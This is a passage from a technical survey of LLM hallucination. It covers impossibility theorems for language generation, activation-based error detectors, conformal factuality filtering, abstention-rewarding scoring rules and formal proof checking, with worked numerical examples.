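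Now suppose we require full breadth, meaning that after some time the learner must be able to output every unseen valid number and nothing else. The opponent can reveal numbers from L₁ until the learner's possible outputs match L₁, then numbers from L₂ until they match L₂, and so on. If the opponent eventually reveals every number, the target is the set of all whole numbers, yet the learner's range was too narrow infinitely often. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved that a general conflict of this kind exists for a large family of generators.

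One example of an error would resolve the conflict. If the learner knew that 8 is invalid, only L₁ to L₇ would remain. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that detectors similarly need examples of errors as well as correct statements.

Requiring only partial breadth also helps. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measure the share of the first n valid strings that the learner ever outputs, as n grows. They proved that one method guarantees a share of at least 1/2 for every countable list. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent can take half of the strings for itself. In the example, the learner can reach 1/2 by risking an error each time the opponent reveals a number that isn't a power of 10. It then outputs the smallest number that neither side has used. If the target is Lⱼ, the opponent can reveal at most j numbers that aren't powers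 of 10, so the learner makes finitely many errors.

### Deadlines, error rates and gaps

The opponent can delay this gambling strategy by revealing only powers of 10 for a million rounds, because the learner has no reason to gamble during that time. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines, so that the i-th valid string counts only if the learner outputs it by round D(i). The paper proves that for some lists, including this one, no learner that eventually stops making errors can guarantee any positive share, however generous the deadlines.

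A learner that keeps risking errors can do better. If D(i) grows faster than linearly in i, Ganju and colleagues' randomised method reaches a share of 1/2 while its error rate falls towards zero. The error rate can't fall too quickly. With D(i) = i², the deadlines of about 1,000 strings have passed after a million rounds, so the error rate by then has to be on the order of 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. Even this method fails when the deadlines are proportional to i. A user who wants varied answers soon is therefore sometimes better served by a low error rate than by a guarantee that errors will stop completely.

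Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, examine what else a learner gains if it may err forever in a limited share of rounds. For every error rate β above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which β is the lowest rate a learner can achieve. For some collections, no learner can guarantee even one valid output. One example is the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, because the opponent can choose a target that leaves out every number the learner outputs.

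These collections are uncountable, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem doesn't cover them. It does cover the list of every set that a program can recognise, because we can number the programs. Panigrahi and colleagues at first let the learner repeat itself, which can make a low error rate misleading. If the learner repeats a few valid strings in 99% of rounds and outputs a new falsehood in the rest, its error rate is 1%, but most of its different outputs are false. They therefore prove the same hierarchy for learners that are not allowed to repeat themselves.

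A learner can also cover half of a language overall and still miss whole regions of it. For example, if the learner outputs every second number but skips k numbers in a row after each 10ᵏ, its overall share is still 1/2, although the gaps grow without limit. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) require coverage in every sufficiently large region. They calculate the best guarantee for each target language when the strings lie along a line. This guarantee can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the target, and one learner can achieve it for all targets.

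With two or more dimensions, as when a model represents text by vectors, one learner can no longer always have the best guarantee for every target, because the best guarantee for one may require a worse guarantee for another. Kleinberg and Wei conclude that designers must decide which possible targets to prioritise.

### Four properties that conflict

The theorems so far define hallucination by comparing outputs with a truth or a target language. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, instead studies how a model combines its internal components. The paper considers four desired properties: each component's output accurately represents its knowledge, the combined answer has no more confidence than the components supplied, every relevant component contributes, and the answer is the best that their knowledge allows. Karpowicz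 proves three theorems, each under its own conditions, showing that these properties cannot all hold at once.

The first theorem treats components such as attention heads as bidders in an auction. It assumes that they hold independent private knowledge and compete to assert a fact they all know. A language model's components need not meet these conditions, because training adjusts the components together to reduce a single loss.

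In the second theorem, the components give probabilities, and they conflict if they assign different probabilities to the token that occurs. Suppose two components give the correct token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model averages them to 0.5. The model's log loss is 0.69 nats, while the average of the two components' losses is 1.20. The difference of 0.51 is the surplus confidence, even though the averaged forecast is less confident than the first component and the token is correct.

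The third theorem is the closest to a real transformer, which adds up its components' contributions to the logits. Its result doesn't require the components to disagree. Suppose two components each contribute a logit of zero to both of two possible tokens. Each component alone would give each token a probability of 1/2, as does the whole model. The components' log losses add up to 1.39 nats, but the model's loss is 0.69. The theorem counts the difference as excess confidence, even though neither component makes one token more likely than the other. Treating the two components as one removes the difference without changing the model's output.

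Karpowicz acknowledges that the gap depends on how we divide the model and that the theorems don't prove any output false. A transformer meets the conditions of the third theorem, but it could still give every response in the error set E a negligible probability. The theorems therefore don't put a lower bound on the error rate used in this report.

### Restricting the questions

Suppose a company deploys a model that answers only questions about the birthdays of its 10,000 employees, in a fixed format. None of these theorems prevents the model from always being right. A program could look up every answer in a table of 10,000 correct entries, and the diagonal argument can't rule out such a program because the argument requires an unlimited supply of inputs. If the model gives a wrong date, the fault lies in its data, training or design.

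Limiting the length of prompts also makes their number finite, but this may be of little practical use. A perfect table of answers then exists in principle, but with a 27-character alphabet and a limit of 20 characters per prompt, it would need about 4 × 10²⁸ entries, too many for anyone to fill in.

Restricting the subject can work even when the number of questions is infinite. Imamura's example is statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. A known algorithm can decide whether each such statement is true. Xu and colleagues point out that the algorithm's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the statement, so a model with a time limit can't answer them all. But a system that runs the algorithm and abstains when time runs out never gives a wrong answer. An algorithm can also decide questions about programs if they include a time limit,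 such as "Does this program print 0 within a million steps?"

The theorems imply that an assistant that accepts questions about arbitrary programs will give a wrong answer, abstain or never finish on infinitely many questions that have definite answers. The theorems don't show how often users will ask one of those questions.

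## Detecting hallucination from a model's activations

A generator that sometimes makes false statements would still be useful if a second program could flag them. Checking each statement against a trusted source is slow, and often no such source exists. Many researchers instead look for signs of falsehood in the generator's own activations, which take little extra computation to read because the model has already produced them. This method could support a guarantee only if true and false statements produced different activations wherever people use the model.

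### Truth directions

The simplest detector of this kind is a direction in the space of activations. We run the model on statements labelled true or false, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

θ = μ_true − μ_false.

A new statement with activations h gets the score θ·h. The detector classifies it as true if the score is above the midpoint between the scores of the average true and average false activations. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, and true statements average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1). Then θ is (2, 2), the midpoint is 0, and a statement at (0.8, 0.3) scores 2.2, so it is classified as true.

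Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced this method in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and called it mass-mean probing. They concluded from plots, probes and interventions on activations that sufficiently large language models linearly represent whether a statement is true or false.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer transformer to demonstrate one possible reason why a model trained only to predict text would develop such a direction. In the transformer's training text, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so telling them apart helped to predict what came next. The transformer first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false with a linear boundary. The paper reports a similar pattern in pretrained models.

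If truth directions arise this way, they depend on which statements appear together in the training text. A misprinted birthday that appears in every otherwise accurate biography of a person would presumably be represented as true.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known version in *Nature* in 2024. Their method groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy across the groups, which is called semantic entropy.

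Suppose we ask for Adam Kalai's birthday five times and get "3 July", "July 3rd", "the third of July", "15 June" and "1 January". All five strings differ, so their entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But there are only three meanings, with shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the semantic entropy is

0.6 log₂(1/0.6) + 2 × 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) = 1.37 bits.

If all five answers had meant 3 July, the semantic entropy would have been 0, the same as for five correct answers. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so the method would have rated a wrong answer as certain. This can happen by chance. A model that gives one wrong date 70% of the time has a 17% chance of giving it five times in a row, and more samples would reveal the disagreement. But extra samples do not help if the model always gives the same wrong date. The method can also produce high entropy when every answer is right, as may happen with a request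 to name any prime number, which has many right answers.

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so Jannik Kossen and colleagues trained probes in 2024 to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. The probes were somewhat less accurate than sampling. Because they predict disagreement among answers rather than error, they should also miss mistakes the model makes consistently.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

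A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. They had models write long answers to thousands of factual prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each of these entities as supported or not. For each token i, the probe then computes

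p_i = σ(w·h_i + b),

where h_i contains the activations in a late layer and σ converts the result into a probability. The score of an entity is the highest p_i among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The LoRA probe also trains added weights inside the model.

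| Test set | AUC, semantic entropy | AUC, linear probe | AUC, LoRA probe | Errors the LoRA probe catches at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematical problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

These results are good, given that the training data included no medical or mathematical prompts from the second and fourth sets. But suppose an answer contains 1,000 entities and 100 of them are invented. At the LongFact rates, the probe would flag 72 of the invented entities and 90 correct ones. Of the 838 entities it didn't flag, 28 (3.3%) would be invented. Obeso and colleagues consider the probe too unreliable for practical use. When they used a probe to stop the model from answering doubtful questions,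 hallucinations fell meaningfully, but the model also lost about half of its correct answers.

The labels add further uncertainty. In a test with errors deliberately inserted into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At these error rates, only 36% of the entities it labelled as invented would really be invented in text where 10% of entities are invented, and 69% in text where 30% are. The AUC therefore measures how well the probes agree with imperfect labels. The probes also don't target false relations between real entities, such as a real person matched with somebody else's birthday.

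*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss non-linear patterns and reports better detection with small neural networks. A more flexible probe is still trained on the same kind of label, so it can't remove this uncertainty.

### Questions that have no answer

Some detectors classify the question instead of the answer. In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) compared easy factual questions with impossible questions and with obscure or misleading ones that models answer correctly only 20–30% of the time. Their "boundary vector" is the difference between the average activations for uncertain and factual questions, scaled to length 1. In a late layer of Qwen-2.5, the average position along this vector was −22.5 for factual questions, 93.9 for obscure or misleading ones and 125.0 for impossible ones.

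Ruscio and Thompson conclude that models detect uncertainty but fail to express it. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of two small models and used its output to raise the score of a word such as "unsure". Refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 and to 99.75% in Qwen 2.5. A simple connection can therefore turn the difference in activations into a refusal, but a system that refused every question would do as well on this test. Such a system would also withhold the 20–30% of answers that would have been right.

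The paper's other geometric evidence is weaker than claimed. Ruscio and Thompson say that uncertain inputs occupy regions with two to three times as many dimensions as factual ones, but their figures for three language models give ratios between 1.3 and 1.6, and only the image model they tested reaches 2.5. They also found that small movements along the boundary vector in late layers barely changed the output, and took this as a sign that uncertainty is cut off from the output. But in their control test, small movements in random directions had about the same effect.

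Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the model wrote anything, they subtracted the highest logit of any token that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the highest logit of any other token. The sign of this difference matched the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time.

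The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.811, but it favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Any AUC other than 0.5 on the whole population proves, by the data-processing inequality, that the activations contain some information about answerability, but not that they contain enough to avoid errors.

To find the responsible components, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer by a gate between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to widen the difference in margin between the two kinds of question, while a second loss term pushed every gate open in one run and closed in another. Components whose gates stayed open despite being pushed closed promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed despite being pushed open promote abstaining. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2% of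 components. Those that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network, and later components often failed to reverse their effect.

A small network that reads only these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did. With this network, the system abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32%. The study excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday for a person whose birthday is on record.

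Semantic entropy did poorly here, with average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.60 for the ten models, although it reached 0.81 on short trivia questions in Obeso and colleagues' tests. It did poorly plausibly because a model can give the same wrong answer every time to a question with a false premise.

### How much information did the answer use?

A model can also fail to use an answer that its prompt contains. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call this a procedural hallucination. In one of their tasks, the prompt assigns the word "apple" to one key and, after some filler text, another word to a second key. It then asks for the first key's word.

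They use Fano's inequality to relate the model's error rate to the information in its answer. Let V be the correct word, equally likely to be any of M candidates, and let Y be the candidate the model chooses. If the error rate is ε, then

I(V;Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1),

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε, in nats. Once we know Y, we may still be uncertain about two things. Whether Y is right accounts for at most h(ε). If it is wrong, which happens with probability ε, choosing among the other M − 1 candidates adds at most ln(M − 1). Subtracting both from the original ln M gives the bound. It is exact when errors are equally common for every answer and spread evenly over the wrong candidates.

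With about 50 candidates and 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B preferred the right candidate 25.5% of the time. Its choices therefore contained at least

3.91 − 0.57 − 2.90 ≈ 0.45 nats

of information about the correct word, out of a possible 3.91. The inequality also limits accuracy. If a representation contains only 0.45 nats about V, no head can pick the right word much more than 25.5% of the time.

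Karim and colleagues also say that a high error rate implies that the model used little information, but an error rate only sets a minimum for the information used. The head from the first section that always prints the day after the correct birthday has an error rate of 100%. At that error rate, Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.004 bits, but the answers contain all 8.51 bits, because we can recover every birthday by subtracting a day.

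A linear probe on the last layer gives better evidence of unused information. On trials where the model chose a wrong candidate, the probe identified the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, its accuracy fell to 39%. In a harder task, which asked for the first of several values of the same key, the corresponding figures were 35.4% and 12.4%. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's correct answers in the first task from 0 to 399 out of 400.

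A detector could flag answers that disagree with such a probe. But in these tasks the prompt contained the right answer and the researchers knew the list of candidates. When a model has never seen somebody's birthday, the probe can't recover the date from its activations.

### New topics and new wording

A truth direction can separate its training statements perfectly but fail when the wording changes. In the two-coordinate example above, suppose the first coordinate is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is set by the same rule after removing any "not". For statements without a "not", the coordinates agree, so the direction (2, 2) works. A true statement with a "not" lies at (1, −1) and a false one at (−1, 1). Both score 0, so the detector can't tell them apart. If the second coordinate were twice as large, the detector would get every negated statement wrong.

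Tests on real models show that detectors transfer partially to new data. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, regardless of how many short examples they used. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. Nguyen and colleagues' network reached 86% to 95% accuracy on one new set of questions and 73% to 80% on another. It beat the sign of the margin in every case, but anyone using it on a third set would have to measure its accuracy again.

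Transfer between models is better. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on text written by another, the AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own text. The probe has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, so it must respond to something in the text itself, perhaps a conflict with facts that the reading model has learned. The probe would probably miss a misconception that both models had learned.

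Statistical mistakes can also make a geometric signal look more general than it is. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) tested whether three supposed types of hallucination have different geometric signatures in GPT-2. The prompts were nearly empty ("The"), ambiguous ("She picked up the bat and") or about unfamiliar combinations of technical terms. There were 15 of each type, and the model continued each prompt for 60 tokens.

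This gives 900 tokens per type, but tokens from the same continuation resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, taking 60 tokens from each continuation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so the 900 tokens provide as much evidence as about 130 independent ones. Korun found that treating tokens as independent inflated statistical significance by a factor of 4 to 16.

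When each prompt counted as one observation, nearly empty and ambiguous prompts were indistinguishable. Unfamiliar topics led to tokens with longer vocabulary vectors than ambiguous prompts did, probably because the words were rarer, and the difference was significant in 18 of 20 runs. In the model's last layer, unfamiliar topics instead produced shorter vectors in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference from nearly empty prompts was significant in only four. The experiment compared types of prompt and didn't check which continuations were false, so even a clear separation wouldn't have shown whether the vectors differ between true and false continuations.

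### Learning to detect from examples

All the trained detectors above needed labelled examples of the cases they were meant to catch. Amin Karbasi and colleagues prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector usually can't do without examples of errors. They adapt the game from the previous section, in which an opponent picks a set from a countable list and reveals its members one by one. Here the set contains the true statements, and the theorem has these further premises:

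- The detector can check whether a statement belongs to any set on the list, and whether the model can produce it.
- There are no prompts and no limits on computing time.
- After some finite time, the detector's verdict on whether the model can produce any falsehood must always be right.

They prove that such a detector exists if and only if a learner could eventually identify the true set. If a learner can identify it, the detector can check the model's possible outputs against it one by one. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to test each set on the list as if it were a model. The detector eventually rejects any set that contains a falsehood, and the revealed examples rule out any set that lacks a true statement. The first set on the list that passes both tests is the true one.

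Karbasi and colleagues give the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on as an example of a list for which no detector exists. The example is wrong, because a learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far, and this guess becomes correct after finitely many steps and stays correct.

The previous section's list, which contains the set of all whole numbers and the sets Lⱼ (the numbers from 1 to j and all the powers of 10), does work as an example. Suppose a model can output any whole number. It hallucinates if the true set is some Lⱼ, but not if the true set is all the whole numbers. As before, the opponent reveals numbers from L₁, then L₂ and so on, but this time it moves to the next set whenever the detector reports a hallucination. If every number eventually appears, the true set is all the whole numbers, and the detector has wrongly reported a hallucination infinitely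 many times.

Labelled errors remove the difficulty. Suppose the opponent reveals every possible statement, correctly labelled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination once it receives a statement labelled false that the model can produce. If the model can err, such a statement eventually appears, so this method works for every countable list.

But the method never confirms that a model is free of errors. Even if a million labelled statements include no falsehood that the model can produce, the next one might be such a falsehood. The theorem also assumes perfect labels, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens with noisy labels and how many labelled errors a detector needs. A language model that gives every string a positive probability can always produce a falsehood, so the verdict on it is known in advance. Users would rather know how often such a model errs or whether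 a particular answer is false, but the theorem covers neither.

### From a detection score to a guarantee

A detector with an AUC close to 1 can still miss some errors at every useful threshold. Suppose it scores 99% of false statements above every true statement and the remaining 1% below every true statement. Its AUC is 0.99, but it would have to flag every statement to catch all the false ones. The lowest-scoring false statements might be the ones that the model repeats most consistently.

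A perfect detector that reads only activations is impossible if the training data may be wrong. Suppose two worlds have identical training text, in which every biography of a certain person gives 3 July as the birthday, but the date is right in one world and a misprint in the other. The same training procedure, with the same random choices, produces the same weights in both. The model's activations when it writes "3 July" are then identical too, so the detector gives the same score in both worlds and must be wrong in one of them.

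Testing a detector on fresh statements with reliable labels can still give a population guarantee, whether or not the detector has found a real truth direction. As with the 3,000 birthday questions in the first section, a large sample without errors puts an upper limit on the share of falsehoods among the statements that pass. But the guarantee applies only to statements drawn in the same way, and the labels must come from a source of truth outside the model.

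## Guarantees from abstaining, calibrating and checking

Testing can bound a model's error rate without any theory of its representation. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n independent answers without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

For p = 3/n, this is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. After n trials without an error, we can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gave the 0.1% limit for the 3,000 birthday questions in the first section. Certifying an error rate below one in a million takes about three million error-free trials. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the test would then need about 4.7 million trials.

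Somebody also has to grade the answers, and three million at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automatic grader is faster, but if it misses half of all errors, the limit doubles to 6/n. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models sometimes mark wrong answers as correct even in mathematics.

The rule also assumes a single test. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on separate samples, and every version has an error rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer would have to test the chosen version again on new questions.

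### Removing doubtful claims

A test measures the error rate a system already has. Conformal methods adjust the system to reach an error rate that the user has chosen. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this for long answers in four steps:

1. Split every answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a score that should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true. One of their scores counts how often a claim recurs when the model answers the same question five more times.
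3. Collect a calibration set of answers, check their claims by hand, and record the highest score of any false claim in each answer.
4. Use these records to choose a threshold, and remove every claim in new answers whose score isn't above it.

Suppose a calibration answer has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the claim at 0.6 is false. The record for this answer is 0.6. Using that as the threshold would remove the false claim, but also the true one at 0.3.

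With 99 calibration answers and an error level of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 records. We don't know a new answer's record, but if the 100 answers are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, that record is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case no false claim survives. For n calibration answers and an error level of α, the threshold is the record with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If no two records are equal, the probability that every surviving claim is true is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

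The theorem holds for any model and any scores, including scores from a probe on the model's activations. It holds even for random scores, but filtering with them would remove far more true claims. The size of the calibration set limits how low the error level can be set. With 99 answers, the lowest possible level is 1%, and a level of one in a million needs 999,999 answers.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 answers, about 16% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true success rate is below 87%. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 answers per task, which they repeatedly split into halves for calibration and testing. The success rate averaged close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points, partly because the test halves were small.

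### How much is left

In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests with GPT-4, only about 25% of biographies contained no false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions people typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from about 75% to about 90%. For mathematical problems, removing only about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

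An answer with no claims left counts as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim and how many still had enough information to answer the question. They tested the method on similar tasks, giving the models an accurate reference text for each question. At strict error levels, many answers became empty or useless. Larger scoring models didn't consistently help. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as much larger language models that rated their confidence.

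One reason for the losses is that each record depends on a single false claim. If the scoring method gives one false claim a very high score, the threshold may rise above the scores of many true claims. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead sort the claims from most to least likely to be true, and keep them until the product of their estimated probabilities would fall below a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.7, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims. If the estimates were right and the claims independent, all three would be true 92% of the time. Because real estimates are imperfect, Noh and colleagues still set the threshold on a calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the estimates being right. They report that this method kept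 substantially more claims than earlier ones at the same target.

A weaker guarantee also lets a method keep more of an answer. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers models that describe images, limits the expected share of false claims among the claims it keeps. A 5% limit allows every 20-claim answer to contain one false claim. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being false, only about 36% of these answers would be entirely true.

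### An average over questions

Conformal factuality's guarantee holds only on average across all questions, so a system can meet a 10% error level and still leave a falsehood in every answer about obscure people, if only 10% of users ask about them. Noh and colleagues calibrate separately for each group of questions, such as each type of medical question. The guarantee then holds within every group, but each group needs its own calibration answers, and a group with only nine can't have an error level below 10%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) instead lets the threshold vary with features of the question, and reports better reliability in subgroups. No useful method can guarantee a fixed success rate for every individual question without assumptions about the distribution.

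The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier crowd-worker annotations that they labelled the claims themselves. If annotators miss a remaining false claim in 5% of answers, a 90% guarantee falls to 85%.

### When users ask something else

Exchangeability fails if the calibration answers differ systematically from those the system later gives. Chen and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 data and applying them to answers from smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers sometimes fell below the target, especially on mathematical problems. Some scoring methods stayed above the target with one model, but they removed many true claims and did not consistently meet the target with other models.

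Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible falsehoods written by a language model. The share of fully correct answers fell sharply. Adding enough falsehoods of the same kind to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but many more answers became empty because the scores couldn't separate these falsehoods from true claims.

As with the bound from KL divergence, a limited change in how often users ask each question causes only a limited loss, but there is no such limit for questions that the calibration distribution never produces. A system could try to reject unfamiliar questions before answering. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which translates instructions into formal specifications, measures how far each instruction's vector lies from its nearest neighbours in a reference set. It declines instructions beyond a threshold distance, which is set to reject at most a chosen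 share of familiar ones. This doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar instructions that get through, and the paper acknowledges that no procedure with a finite sample can detect them all.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

The methods above add a filter to a finished model. Developers could also train the model itself to abstain, but this requires scores that reward abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above t. Kalai and colleagues also give an equivalent rule in which abstaining earns nothing and an error costs

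L = t/(1 − t)

points. For t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points.

Ordinary accuracy sets t to zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that might give some credit for "I don't know". Even under WildBench's instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4 points out of 10, less than the 5 or 6 that an answer with factual errors could score.

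Two OpenAI models show this effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of them and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% for o4-mini with the same prompt.

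In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran a larger experiment on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They compared ordinary answers with a consistency check, in which the model answered twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from the published scores with and without an error penalty, and rounding could change them by a point or two.

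| Model | Correct / wrong / abstained | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check reduced both errors and accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Between 13% and 37% of the answers that the models still gave were wrong. These figures don't describe everyday use, because SimpleQA consists of obscure questions and the models ran with default settings. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, which made one of the models.

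Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. When errors carried no penalty, they changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The check now improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tested, including zero. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. With a 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the scoring rule in the question made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

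If a model's confidence were calibrated, answering only when that confidence was above t would guarantee that at most a share 1 − t of its answers were wrong. The negative scores show that these models exceeded that limit. A scoring rule can encourage calibration during training, but developers still have to test for it on new questions.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a filter that doesn't rely on the model's own estimate of its confidence. The filter averages three numbers between 0 and 1: the agreement among three answers, their stability when the question is reworded, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. If the average is below 0.45, the system abstains. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, when a question's two sources contradicted each other, the filter let through 70% of the answers when it should have abstained.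 The models had picked one source and consistently repeated its answer.

Telling these two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented every such error, but it also led them to decline one of the ten answerable questions. Each type had only ten questions, and ten trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

### Checking every output

A system can also generate many candidates and release only one that an external checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepts an invalid candidate with probability at most ε, whatever happened in earlier attempts, and the system makes at most q attempts. The chance of an invalid output in any one attempt is at most ε, and adding these chances gives

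P(invalid output) ≤ qε.

With ε = 0.1% and 100 attempts, the limit is 10%. To reduce it to 1%, we would need a checker that accepts at most one invalid candidate in 10,000.

The bound counts attempts that end without an output as successes, so the error rate among released outputs can be much higher, especially on hard tasks. Soh and Lim describe success in long robot tasks as a rare event because every action has to be valid and the last one has to reach the goal. If a plan has 100 steps and each is independently valid 95% of the time, only 0.6% of plans are valid. If a checker then accepts every valid plan and 1% of invalid ones, 63% of the plans it accepts will be invalid. Soh and Lim conclude that a system whose checker makes mistakes needs a search that adapts as it goes.

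If a generator adapts its search to the checker's verdicts, it may find the particular errors that the checker misses, so ε can be far higher than in a test on ordinary mistakes.

### Proof checkers and what a statement means

In mathematics, ε can be close to zero. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem only if a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a formal proof. If the kernel has no errors, qε is zero for any number of attempts, and even a generator that is nearly always wrong can't make the system certify a false theorem. Limits on computability prevent such a system from settling every statement, but it can abstain on those it can't settle.

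Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing and using it, rather than by checking it formally. DeMillo and Lipton return to this argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October 2026. OpenAI claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and Lean had verified 162 of the papers.

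Their most important objection for a guarantee concerns specification, the translation of a problem into a formal statement. A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. For example, they discuss Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities but had no precise way to exclude the others. V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside it. If a formal definition admits only convex solids, a verified proof of the formula doesn't cover either shape.

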